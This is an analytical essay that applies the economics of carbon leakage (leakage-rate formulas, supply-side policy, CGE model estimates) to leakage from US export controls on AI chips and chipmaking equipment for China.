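# Carbon leakage research as an analogy for leakage from semiconductor export controls

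## Carbon leakage, chip export controls and the basis for comparing them

Carbon leakage is the rise in greenhouse gas emissions outside a regulated area that results from climate policy inside it. A country that taxes carbon or caps its emissions makes steel and cement more expensive to produce. If its neighbours don't do the same, some orders move to foreign plants, whose extra emissions offset part of the cut at home. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, as *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* (2024) points out, so the climate benefits only from the part of the cut that is not offset. Economists have studied the effect since the early 1990s.

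Export controls on AI chips face a similar problem. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. But a Dutch or Japanese company may sell the machine that an American one cannot. Traders may ship chips through Malaysia to China, or a Chinese manufacturer, short of foreign chips, may get better at making its own. In each case, the control keeps less from China than the drop in American sales suggests. Writers on AI policy discuss these routes as diversion, smuggling, decoupling or backfilling (sales by foreign suppliers that replace the withheld exports), but they mostly lack a common measure. Carbon researchers have one and have debated it for a few decades.

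### The leakage rate and the carbon channels

*Carbon Tariff*, a paper on border charges for carbon, gives the usual measure of carbon leakage, which is the increase in emissions that a unilateral policy causes abroad divided by the reduction it causes at home.

Leakage rate = (increase elsewhere caused by the policy ÷ reduction in the regulated region) × 100%

If a region cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20% and world emissions fall by 80 tonnes. More generally, a cut of *A* tonnes at a leakage rate *L* lowers world emissions by *A* × (1 − *L*) tonnes.

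The leakage rate can be below 0% or above 100%. At −10%, emissions elsewhere also fall, by 10 tonnes in the example, so global emissions fall by 110 tonnes. A rate above 100% means the policy has backfired. At 120%, the region cuts its 100 tonnes, other countries add 120, and the total rises by 20. That could happen if production moved to much dirtier plants. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on systems that cap emissions and let firms trade the permits. The modelled rates it collects range from −8.25% to 90%, so they include negative leakage but no backfire.

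Emissions in a fast-growing economy rise for many reasons, and only the part caused by another country's climate policy counts as leakage. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without that policy, so every leakage rate relies on an estimate of this counterfactual, whether from a model or a statistical comparison.

Economists usually trace leakage through five channels. The first is fuel prices. When a region burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and buyers elsewhere burn more. The second is competitiveness, as producers who pay for carbon lose sales to producers who do not. The third is relocation, a slower process in which firms build their next plant, or move an existing one, where carbon costs less (Chen and colleagues count this as part of competitiveness). The fourth is technology, which tends to reduce leakage because firms develop cleaner methods under the policy,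 and these spread abroad and lower emissions there. The fifth is income, since the other channels shift prices and trade, which makes people abroad richer or poorer and changes how much they consume. Chen and colleagues add internal leakage, which arises when a policy covers some firms in a sector but not their competitors.

### What the United States restricts

An export control of this kind is a licence requirement. The government publishes a list of products and destinations, a company that wants to ship a listed product applies for permission, and officials grant or refuse it. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse by default, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, is in charge of the controls.

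The controls cover AI accelerators and chipmaking equipment. AI accelerators are chips for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. BIS uses performance thresholds to define which ones are restricted, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the relevant entries in its control list as 3A090 and 4A090. Chipmaking equipment turns silicon wafers into chips. It includes etching tools and the extreme ultraviolet lithography systems made by the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuit patterns. Older "legacy" chips, used in cars and industrial machinery, mostly fall outside the restrictions.

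Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment differ in how they leak. An accelerator that never arrives deprives the buyer of computing power this year, whereas a missing lithography machine deprives a Chinese factory of all the chips it would have made over the machine's working life. The alternatives also differ. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research service, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) describe the EU, Japan and the United States as sharing the technological lead in equipment, so a Chinese factory that loses its American supplier has other possible suppliers. Their trade data are consistent with this, since US chip exports to China fell after the controls while other countries' equipment exports to China rose.

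American law also applies to foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, a firm outside the United States whose products rely on American technology may need an American licence to sell them to China. Carbon prices do not apply abroad in this way. The EU, for example, cannot make an Indian steelworks pay for the emissions in steel that it sells to Brazil.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

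The present system dates from October 2022. BIS had already restricted some chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei and to military users, and in August 2022 it added limits on Nvidia's AI chips.

- **October 2022:** BIS restricted advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole. It extended the foreign direct product rule and required Americans engaged in certain semiconductor activities to obtain licences.
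- **2023:** Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on some of their own equipment. Chinese firms bought machines in bulk right up to the day these took effect, according to The Diplomat (2024). In October BIS tightened its rules on both chips and equipment.
- **December 2024:** BIS put 140 more companies on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. It also widened the foreign direct product rule and added high-bandwidth memory, a component of accelerators, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* records.
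- **January to May 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for the whole world with countries in tiers, and a separate rule on due diligence by foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- **Later in 2025:** The government dropped a ban on sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Phenomenal World (2025) credits personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.
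- **January 2026:** BIS moved the more powerful H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions.
- **May 2026:** BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap to close, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports.
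- **November 2026:** A new rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the whole period as an expansion "in fits and starts". That seems fair, given the H20 and H200 decisions partway through. The November rule was still the latest change when Gonzalez reported on it on 3 December in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (2026). Feith testified in 2026 that stated policy still keeps Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips off limits to China, but also complained of drift in how the administration applies its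 policy.

### Setting the two side by side

No published study appears to work through the whole comparison, though several authors have drawn parts of it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) makes the most explicit link between carbon and computing power, proposing tradable permits for large AI training runs, modelled on the EU's carbon market. Christoph does not focus on leakage and warns against stretching the analogy ("Compute is not harm"). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word "leakage" for computation that moves to another state or country to escape a tax on data centres. In *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, Hwang (2026) applies trade economics directly to chip controls and complains that economists are "largely absent from the room", but does not discuss carbon.

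Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, come closest in substance. They work out the best export taxes on dual-use goods (goods with both military and civilian uses, including chips) and relate this work to research on how trade taxes should correct for carbon emissions. Their simulations of a possible conflict between the United States and China give two results familiar from carbon economics. American export policy is much more powerful when a Western coalition coordinates it, and reshipping through third countries halves the impact of trade policy. A leakage rate of 50% would also halve a policy's impact, but Alekseev and Lin measure effects on relative military strength and consumption, which may not change in proportion to the number of chips.

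The table pairs the main terms. It is an inference from two literatures that grew up separately.

| Climate policy | Chip export controls | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated region | Controlling country, here the United States, with any allies that apply the same control | Well |
| Emissions abroad that the policy causes | Supplies that reach the target country by other routes because of the control | Well in form, but chips have no natural common unit |
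| Carbon price gap between regions | Licence requirement | Loosely: a licence has no posted price and a refusal amounts to a ban |
| Border carbon adjustment, a charge on the carbon in imports | Uncertain: perhaps the foreign direct product rule, perhaps matching controls by allies | Unsettled |

The second row compares where leakage can go. Carbon can leak to any country, because all countries share one atmosphere, but chip leakage counts only if China or a Chinese company gets the chips or the use of them. If a Malaysian firm buys more accelerators and uses them itself, nothing has leaked. If it sends them on to China or rents them to a Chinese company, that is leakage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes much the same view. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026; "Super Intelligence" is the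 administration's name for AI) explained the November rule as a way to stop firms from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Chips that BIS licenses for China should not be counted as leakage, because licensing them loosens the control, which is a change in the policy rather than a failure of it.

Units are the harder problem in that row. Tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, but accelerators vary enormously in computing power. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200. If a control withholds 1,000 H200s and buyers find 1,200 chips of the H20's strength elsewhere, leakage is 120% measured in chips and 20% measured in computing power. The second figure is surely better for AI, though it ignores how much harder it is to make many weak chips work together. According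 to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), firms without high-end chips can be expected to look for ways to make this kind of substitution, using larger numbers of lower-grade chips.

The baseline is also hard to establish, perhaps harder than it is for carbon. China was already investing large sums of public money in its chip industry under its Made in China 2025 programme before the October 2022 controls, so some of the Chinese chips now on the market would exist without them. A leakage rate should count only the additional chips that the controls caused, which are hard to distinguish from the rest.

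As for the third row, a licence requirement has no published price as carbon does, but economists can estimate the tax that would have had the same effect. Bonnet and colleagues estimate an equivalent export tax of roughly 4–7% for US semiconductor exports. Hwang writes of a premium of several hundred percent on restricted chips in markets that cannot legally buy them, but does not derive the figure. Both could be right, because customs categories group controlled accelerators with many ordinary chips, which probably lowers the first figure, while the second covers only restricted chips. The larger figure is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to smuggle or whether to build a rival product.

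The table does not show that the two policies act on different sides of the market. A carbon price is mainly a demand-side policy. It discourages the use of fossil fuel, which lowers the world price of fuel, and leakage comes from buyers who then burn more. A chip control is a supply-side policy that holds goods back from a market, so buyers there offer more for what remains, and leakage comes from sellers who respond to those offers.

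## How a supply cut raises prices and draws out other suppliers

The fuel-price channel can cause leakage even if no factory closes or moves. When a group of rich countries taxes the burning of fuel, their manufacturers use less energy, their households buy fewer energy-intensive goods, and sellers have more oil than they can sell at the old world price. The price falls, and buyers in countries without the tax take up part of the surplus. Weisbach and Kortum (2023), in *Climate Change Policy in the International Context*, treat this change in the foreign energy price as the core of the leakage problem.

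A limit on extraction raises the price instead. If the same countries tax every barrel extracted within their borders, some of their wells become unprofitable. Companies close those wells or never drill them, so world supply shrinks and the price rises. Foreign users burn less, but foreign producers earn more on each barrel, so they pump more. Weisbach and Kortum call this extra output "extraction leakage".

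The same policy therefore lowers fuel use abroad and raises fuel production there. *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* calls the drop in use "negative carbon leakage", counting leakage by fuel use rather than production. The world burns roughly as much fuel as it extracts, so the extra foreign production is the part of the coalition's cut that other countries have undone. For a supply cut, the leakage rate is this extra production divided by the coalition's own reduction.

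Hoel (1994), in *Efficient Climate Policy in the Presence of Free Riders*, points out that policies on supply and on demand have identical economic consequences if every country takes part, but different ones when some stay out.

A chip control restricts supply, so it should resemble the extraction limit. A fall in demand hurts rival suppliers by lowering the price, while a cut in someone else's supply helps them by raising it. The trade data that Bonnet and colleagues collected fit the second pattern, since other countries sold China more chipmaking equipment after the American controls. The premium on restricted chips that Hwang describes also fits. The resemblance weakens further on, but it is close enough to make the carbon formulas useful.

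### The two leakage formulas

Both formulas come from market clearing, the condition that buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers offer. They use elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. A supply elasticity of 2 means that sellers offer 2% more when the price rises by 1%.

Let Q be total sales and s the share that suppliers outside the coalition hold. Their supply elasticity is e_S. The demand elasticity is e_D, written here as a positive number although buyers purchase less as the price rises. The coalition withdraws a small quantity and the price rises by a fraction p. Then:

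Extra output from other suppliers = e_S × s × Q × p

Fall in purchases = e_D × Q × p

Every unit that the coalition withdraws must turn up in one of these two lines. Either another supplier replaces it or a buyer goes without. Leakage is the first line divided by the sum of both, and Q and p cancel:

L = e_S·s ÷ (e_S·s + e_D)

Suppose other suppliers sell 20 of the 100 chips in a market, so s = 0.2, and that e_D = 1. If those suppliers respond weakly to price, with e_S = 0.5, and the coalition withdraws 11 chips, the price rises by 10%, the others sell one more chip and purchases fall by ten. Leakage is 1/11, or about 9%. If the other suppliers have the same market share but respond strongly, with e_S = 5, the same withdrawal raises the price by only 5.5%, because they replace half of it, and leakage is 50%.

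For a cut in demand, let d be the share of use outside the coalition, e_D the demand elasticity of those outside users and e_S the supply elasticity of all producers. The mirror formula is:

L = e_D·d ÷ (e_D·d + e_S)

A higher supply elasticity increases leakage from rival suppliers in the first formula but reduces leakage in the second, because producers who readily cut output when the price falls leave less cheap fuel for others to burn.

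Kortum and Weisbach (2021), in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*, derive tax rates that contain both formulas. In their model, if a coalition taxes only extraction, the best rate is the harm from a tonne of carbon multiplied by (1 − L), where L is the leakage rate. The same rule holds for a tax on consumption alone, with its own leakage rate. In their 2015 data, countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, extracted 73% of the world's fossil carbon and consumed 57% of it. With their central elasticities (0.5 for supply and 1 for demand), the formulas give leakage of about 27% for an OECD cut in extraction and 53% for a cut in consumption. Raising the foreign supply elasticity to 2, their alternative value, reverses the ranking, with leakage of 59% for extraction and 26% for consumption. These rates assume a simplified world with one freely traded fuel, so the reversal is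 more informative than the levels.

The formulas hold for small changes, and an embargo isn't one. As the coalition withdraws, the other suppliers' share of what is left grows, and each further unit leaks more than the last. If the elasticities in the chip example stayed constant all the way, and the coalition withdrew all 80 of its chips, the results would be:

| Other suppliers' elasticity | Leakage, small cut | Leakage, full withdrawal | Price after full withdrawal |
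|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 18% | 2.9 times the old price |
| 5 | 50% | 71% | 1.3 times the old price |

Real elasticities would be unlikely to stay constant over such a range, because factories run out of capacity and buyers find substitutes if the price rises far enough. A worse problem is that the formula leaves out new entrants. If rivals start with no sales, s is zero and the formula gives zero leakage, even if many firms would enter at a higher price. This mistake is easy to make with chip controls, because market shares alone can make a dominant seller's product seem safe from replacement.

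The last column suggests how to interpret the price of smuggled or scarce chips. If rivals could easily supply a close substitute, the price could not rise very far. Hwang's figure of several hundred percent therefore suggests that rivals are slow to expand supply, though part of it presumably pays smugglers for their risk. It does not prove that leakage is low. If the rivals in the example stay just as slow but buyers are desperate, with a demand elasticity of 0.2, a full withdrawal pushes the price to ten times its old level and leakage reaches 54%, because a high enough price draws substantial extra output even from slow suppliers.

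### Evidence from oil taxes

Governments change oil taxes fairly often, which gives economists something close to an experiment on supply cuts. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) studies 84 reforms of production taxes between 2000 and 2019, of which 54 were increases and 30 were decreases. The average change was about five percentage points. Many oil companies operate in several countries, so the study could compare what a company did where the tax changed with what it did elsewhere over the same years. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected the company as a whole, such as better technology or a new view of future prices.

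An extra percentage point of tax reduced spending on exploration by 2.6% on average and the amount of oil discovered by about 4.3%. Conventional fields that were already running carried on as before, but shale and other unconventional fields cut production. Exploration responded slowly, falling by 2.2% per point of tax in the first five years and by about 4% after that.

These measured responses are not yet estimates of leakage, because the comparison holds the world oil price constant and leakage works through that price. To estimate leakage, Ahlvik and colleagues put the responses into a model of the world oil market, built up from 26,740 fields, and ran it from 2020 to 2100. In one scenario, only the OECD countries, which produce 30% of the world's oil, raise their production taxes by 20 percentage points. The table gives the resulting leakage. The last column gives a rough estimate of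 the foreign supply elasticity that would produce each rate, calculated by solving the supply formula for it with s = 0.7.

| Period | Leakage if e_D = 0.5 | Leakage if e_D = 0.2 | Implied foreign supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 16% | 37% | about 0.15 |
| 2050 | 41% | 70% | 0.5–0.7 |
| 2100 | 58% | 82% | 1.0–1.3 |

Leakage grows with time because suppliers outside the OECD respond more slowly to the higher price. In the first few years, only unconventional fields can respond, and most of these are in OECD countries. Later, companies outside the OECD explore more, find more oil, and develop fields that were unprofitable at the old price. Over the whole period, other countries replace 47–73% of the oil that the OECD leaves in the ground.

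The difference between the two middle columns is due to demand. When drivers and airlines cut back readily, a small price rise balances the market and gives foreign producers little reason to expand. When buyers are reluctant to cut back, the price has to rise much further, which draws out more foreign supply.

The model keeps the demand elasticity fixed, although people find more substitutes for oil over time, and it leaves out the exhaustion of cheap reserves. Both effects might lower leakage again after 2100. The researchers also warn that companies may have expected some of the tax changes to be temporary. If so, they reacted less than they would have to permanent changes, and a permanent policy would cause more leakage than estimated. On the other hand, producers who expect a long but temporary surcharge might pump faster now and have less left for later.

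A supply cut can be worthwhile even when leakage is high. Holtsmark's *Supply-side climate policy in Norway* reports a 2017 study by Fæhn and colleagues that compared extracting less oil in Norway with burning less fuel there. Each tonne cut through lower extraction reduces world emissions by 0.353 tonnes (about 65% leakage), while each tonne cut through lower fuel use reduces them by 0.676 tonnes (about 32% leakage). Yet the cheapest way for Norway to reduce world emissions by five million tonnes would get about two-thirds of the reduction from extracting less oil. Norway has old fields that earn little profit, so closing them costs less than reducing domestic fuel use further, even after allowing for the oil that other producers supply instead.

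The oil results suggest what to expect of chips, although the percentages do not carry over. A chip factory running at full capacity is like a conventional oil well, because a higher price does not raise its output much in the short term. New factories and chip designs are like oil exploration, which is slow and expensive, and Chinese accelerator output is the obvious place to look for that kind of response. Chips can also reach buyers quickly, mostly from existing stocks and through traders who redirect them, which has no close parallel in an oil field. Leakage from a chip control could therefore start earlier than leakage from an oil tax and still grow for years.

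Expectations probably matter at least as much. An investor in a Chinese chip factory must guess whether American rivals will return to the market before the factory pays for itself. The reversals over the H20 and the H200 may have made that investment look riskier, which would reduce leakage, though they also let more American chips through. The effect on investment would be small if the Chinese government has decided to replace foreign chips regardless of US policy.

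### An embargo on one buyer

The comparison with oil assumes that the coalition produces less. When an oil company stops drilling, the oil stays in the ground and no one can buy it. But when the United States refuses an export licence for China, Nvidia can still sell the same accelerator to a customer in Texas or France, so world supply need not shrink. The price rises in China and may fall elsewhere.

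Unlike a general supply cut, an embargo on one buyer can fail without anyone producing more, because suppliers can swap buyers. This is called reshuffling, and it can undo the whole embargo when goods are interchangeable. In a hypothetical market for 100 identical machines a year, American firms make 40, other firms make 60, and China buys 30. The United States then forbids its firms to sell to China. The other suppliers send China all 30 machines, and the customers they drop buy American machines instead. The American firms have complied fully, but China gets all the machines it wanted, every factory makes as many as before, and the price barely changes.

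An embargo can leak heavily even when the country imposing it has a dominant market share. If rivals make only 20 of the 100 machines, as assumed earlier, China's 30 might include 24 from American firms and six from rivals. The embargo removes the 24, but the rivals can redirect their other 14 machines to China. China then has 20 in all, and leakage is 14/24, or 58%. The formula for a small general cut gave 9% for rivals with the same market share and sluggish production. Leakage is higher here because suppliers can change customers much faster than they can build factories.

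The formula still works for an embargo if its terms refer to the Chinese market alone. Then s is the share of Chinese purchases that already comes from outside the coalition, and e_S measures how readily other suppliers sell more *to China*, whether they make the extra goods or divert them from other customers. This elasticity can be large even when the elasticity of production is close to zero.

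*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad 2012) describes a similar case in which buyers, rather than suppliers, withdraw. If rich countries boycott timber from tropical forests, its price falls and other buyers take more of it, so the boycott may save few trees. This leakage works through the price rather than through a pure swap, but the boycott fails for the same reason. It removes one trading relationship from a market in which others can form.

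How much buyers of chips and chipmaking tools can swap suppliers depends on how interchangeable the products are, which varies a lot across the controlled goods. Swapping is hardest for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines because only ASML makes them. If the Netherlands blocks their export to China, there is no second supplier whose customers could switch to ASML and free up machines for Chinese buyers. For etching, American and Japanese firms both make capable tools, so a Chinese factory can order from Japan while a Korean one buys American. Even then, the swap takes time, because a factory tunes its process around particular machines, and replacing them means months of tests and some spoiled wafers.

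AI accelerators fall somewhere between. Few companies make good ones, and a buyer who changes supplier also has to adapt its software. An engineer whose code runs on Nvidia chips won't treat another firm's chip as equivalent, even if its raw speed is similar. These differences limit swaps between brands but not within a brand. An H200 in Malaysia is identical to one in Shenzhen, so a dealer who buys legally in one country and resells in the other faces only legal risk and transport costs. Cheap access for everyone except China makes that trade more attractive. This helps explain Alekseev and Lin's result that reshipping halves the impact of trade policy.

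The foreign direct product rule limits reshuffling by reducing the number of suppliers who are free to swap. In the example with 100 machines, it would stop some non-American firms from selling to China if their products rely on American technology and their governments tolerate the rule.

The export figures from Bonnet and colleagues do not show how much reshuffling took place, because higher equipment sales to China by other countries could mean either that their factories made more machines or that other customers received fewer. Extra production is limited in the short run and usually raises costs. Redirected sales can begin with the next order, but they can't grow further once China is buying everything made by the suppliers still free to sell there. Comparing those suppliers' sales to China with their sales to everyone else would help distinguish extra production from redirected sales.

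### Acting on both sides of the market

If a tax on use lowers the foreign price and a tax on extraction raises it, a coalition can use both so that their effects offset each other. Hoel found that combining demand-side and supply-side policies is generally better than using either alone, and that a coalition harmed enough by emissions should tax both production and consumption. Kortum and Weisbach reach a similar conclusion in a model with trade in manufactured goods, and the 2025 version of their paper keeps the combination. In their simulations, the foreign energy price still changes under the combination, but by less, so producers and users outside the coalition have less reason to change what they do.

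The right mix depends on who responds more. Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues (2022), in *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax*, derive a simple rule for a coalition that taxes extraction and consumption:

extraction tax ÷ consumption tax = response of foreign demand ÷ response of foreign supply

Both responses are changes in quantity for a given change in price. Suppose a tonne of carbon does $100 of harm, and a small price change moves foreign demand by three units and foreign supply by one. The coalition should then tax extraction at $75 a tonne and consumption at $25. If foreign supply does not respond at all, the coalition should put the whole $100 tax on extraction, because there is no extraction leakage.

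A government that restricts chip exports would also like a way to reduce demand, because that would hold down the price that draws rivals into the Chinese market. A climate coalition can tax its own use of fuel, which helps because its own emissions are part of the problem. Cutting American demand for AI chips would backfire, because American use is not what the export controls are meant to prevent. If American firms bought fewer accelerators, factories would have spare capacity and foreign suppliers would look harder for customers in China. On this logic, high demand at home makes the control more effective, since a Japanese toolmaker or a Korean memory firm with a full order book has less reason to seek Chinese buyers.

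Refusing to buy Chinese chips has a similar flaw, because in the short run it leaves more of them for Chinese users. Over several years, though, it might deprive Chinese manufacturers of revenue and experience.

The United States has little control over the remaining source of demand, Chinese buyers themselves. It can sell them weaker chips, which satisfies part of their demand and lowers the price that a Chinese rival can charge. Allowing the H20 had roughly this effect. But this is a smaller supply cut, not a separate policy tool. The sales certainly add computing power to China, and they reduce its total only if they discourage a larger amount of rival output, which is uncertain.

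Harstad proposes a different solution, which is to change foreign supply directly. In the model, a climate coalition buys the foreign deposits of coal, oil or gas that are most expensive to exploit and leaves them in the ground. Their owners would earn little from them and so sell cheaply, and these are also the deposits that would come into use if the price rose a little. Once the coalition has bought them, a small price rise brings out no extra foreign fuel, so the coalition can cut its own extraction without leakage. The argument needs a working market in deposits and owners who are willing to sell, but Harstad notes that countries already sell and license the right to extract their minerals.

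Controls on chipmaking equipment may have some of the same effect as buying up China's chip factories and closing them, which the United States can hardly do. When accelerators become scarce in China, the high price rewards Chinese manufacturers for making more, but those that cannot get advanced machines have trouble doing so. In terms of the formula, the equipment control lowers e_S in the market for accelerators. A chip control and an equipment control therefore support each other in a way that two separate supply cuts would not, and a country that imposed only the chip control would leave its strongest competitors free to expand.

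The equipment control also leaks. The closest equivalent to Harstad's purchase would be to pay foreign toolmakers for the Chinese sales they give up. The alternative is to persuade their governments to join the control. For carbon, Weisbach and colleagues likewise recommend that a coalition try hardest to include the countries whose energy supply responds most to price. Including them can also substitute for border charges on goods. For equipment, this means the Netherlands and Japan should matter more to the United States than a much larger group of countries that make no advanced tools and could not replace an American machine at any price.

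## How large carbon leakage is estimated to be

The leakage formulas describe one good in one market, but a carbon price changes the cost of fuel, steel, cement and everything made from them in many countries at once. To estimate leakage for a whole policy, economists therefore usually use a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, which simulates the world economy with supply equal to demand in every market. These models mostly give leakage rates between 10% and 30%, though some rates are far outside that range. Other economists look for leakage in data collected after a policy has taken effect. The data show little leakage through trade in goods, but clear signs of it in where firms invest.

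### How a model produces a leakage rate

*Carbon Leakage in a Small Open Economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2021) uses a CGE model, GTAP-E, to estimate how much of a Danish emissions cut would be offset by higher emissions abroad. This version of the model divides the world into 30 regions with 19 industries each. The industries buy labour, capital, land, fuel and one another's products, and a single household represents all consumers in each region.

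The model starts with data on the world economy in 2014, which record who made what, who bought it and how much each industry emitted. Its equations reproduce these data. The researchers then add a Danish tax of $50 per tonne of greenhouse gas and solve for the new prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Danish cement costs more, so some buyers order it from other countries. Danish firms burn less fuel, so fuel gets slightly cheaper for everyone else. Workers who leave Danish heavy industry find jobs in other Danish sectors.

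Comparing the two snapshots gives the leakage rate. In the main long-run case, Danish emissions fall by 8.0 million tonnes. Emissions in the rest of the EU rise by 3.3 million tonnes and those outside the EU by 1.2 million. Leakage is therefore (3.3 + 1.2)/8.0, or 56%.

This method automatically provides a counterfactual, because the two snapshots differ only in the tax, but its results depend entirely on the equations. This model also doesn't trace the path between the snapshots, so it can't show how leakage builds up over time. It leaves out the spread of cleaner technology abroad, and Beck and colleagues accept that this omission may make their leakage rates too high.

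In the model, leakage through trade depends crucially on the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between different countries' versions of the same good. The model treats Danish and Polish cement, for example, as similar but not identical. If the Danish price rises by 5% relative to the Polish one, the ratio of Danish to Polish cement that buyers choose falls by about 14% with an elasticity of 3 and about 25% with an elasticity of 6. The higher the elasticity, the more production moves abroad and the higher the leakage rate.

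How much this matters depends on the study. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, estimate that choosing high values instead of low ones adds about 3.4 percentage points to the leakage rate. That effect is modest, but bigger changes to the assumptions can change the estimate drastically. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, cite a 2005 study by Babiker in which leakage ranges from 25% to 130%, depending on how easily buyers substitute between energy-intensive goods and how firms in those industries compete. Leakage above 100% means that the policy increases global emissions.

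### What the models predict

Branger and Quirion's review was the standard benchmark for about a decade. It collected 310 estimates from 25 studies dated 2004 to 2012, nearly all of them CGE studies of groups of rich countries. Without a border charge on carbon, the typical range is 5–25% and the mean is 14%. The lowest estimate is 2% and the highest is 41%. The size of the coalition, the depth of its cuts and the features of each model explained about half of the variation. From these results, Branger and Quirion predicted leakage of 17% for Europe acting alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 7–27%.

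Chen and colleagues, whose range of −8.25% to 90% appeared earlier, also drew on 25 modelling studies. Their mean is 27.27%, almost double the older review's, but they call it illustrative and warn against applying it to other schemes. The higher mean doesn't show that leakage has doubled, because the two reviews cover different policies. Chen and colleagues include only emissions trading systems, some of which cover a single state or region. One study in their review puts leakage from California's system at 45%, which isn't surprising because power companies there can buy electricity from neighbouring states.

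The reviews also disagree about whether CGE models give higher leakage rates than other models. Branger and Quirion found that their rates are about 6 percentage points higher, while Chen and colleagues found that they are 17 points lower. This is probably because the two reviews compare CGE models with different kinds of models. In Branger and Quirion's older review, the other models mostly cover a few heavy industries and leave out the fuel-price channel, so their rates are low. In Chen and colleagues' review, many of them cover electricity or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage tends to be high and the rest of the economy can't dampen it. Neither result is strong evidence about which kind of model is more accurate.

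Both reviews find that larger coalitions leak less, but their estimates of the effect differ. In Chen and colleagues' newer analysis, each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions that a policy covers lowers the leakage rate by about 4.7 points. Branger and Quirion's figure is about 1.4 points. If Europe, with 15% of world emissions at the time, had gained enough partners to cover 71%, the leakage rate would have fallen by about 26 points on Chen and colleagues' estimate and about 8 on Branger and Quirion's.

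Which country joins a coalition can matter more than how many countries belong to it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through the competitiveness channel drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort. China has a huge market and energy-intensive factories, so much of the production Europe loses would otherwise move there. For the fuel-price channel, another study in the review gives more weight to countries that export fuel. These differences don't show up in an average slope per 10 points of emissions, which counts a tonne covered in China the same as a tonne covered anywhere else.

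It is unclear whether a stricter policy has a higher leakage *rate*, because it moves more emissions abroad but also cuts more at home. For European cuts of 10%, 20% and 30%, Branger and Quirion report one model in which leakage rises from 15% to 18% and then 21%, and another in which it falls from 32% to 29% and then 27%. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of the size of the target on the leakage rate.

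Caron (2022), in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, reviewed both models and statistical studies and concluded that economy-wide leakage rates average 10–30%, with much higher rates in some sectors. Caron summarizes this as "some, but not too much", which seems a fair reading of the evidence for large economies.

### Countries that act alone

Misch and Wingender, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, used data rather than a CGE model to estimate leakage for individual countries. Carbon prices had been too low and too similar for their effects to be measured well, so they used energy prices, which differ far more between countries and largely reflect taxes. Their data cover 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. They compared sectors within the same country and year so that a recession or a jump in the world oil price would not distort the result.

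When a sector's energy price rises by 1%, its emissions fall by about 0.52% and the carbon embodied in its exports (the emissions from making them) falls by about 0.32%. The carbon embodied in imports barely changes. Misch and Wingender assume that foreign consumption stays the same, so foreign producers must make up for the lost exports and supply any extra imports. That gives a leakage rate for each country:

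L = (b_X·X − b_M·M) ÷ (b_Y·Y)

Here X is the carbon in exports, M is the carbon in imports, Y is domestic emissions, and each b is how strongly the matching quantity responds to energy prices. Because imports hardly respond, the leakage rate is a little more than 0.6 times X/Y. A country that exports a larger share of the carbon it emits therefore has a higher leakage rate.

| Country or group | Carbon in exports, relative to domestic emissions | Leakage rate |
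|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 7% |
| China | 22% | 14% |
| 15 western EU countries, including the UK, as one bloc | 22% | 15% |
| Germany | 34% | 22% |
| Denmark | 32% | 24% |
| Belgium | 52% | 35% |

The average leakage rate across all countries is 25%. Small countries tend to have higher rates because they trade more of what they make. A Belgian steelworks, for example, has foreign competitors nearby and exports much of its output, while an American one sells mostly to Americans. But country size affects the leakage rate only through trade. Germany emits almost 28 times as much as Denmark in these data and has nearly the same rate.

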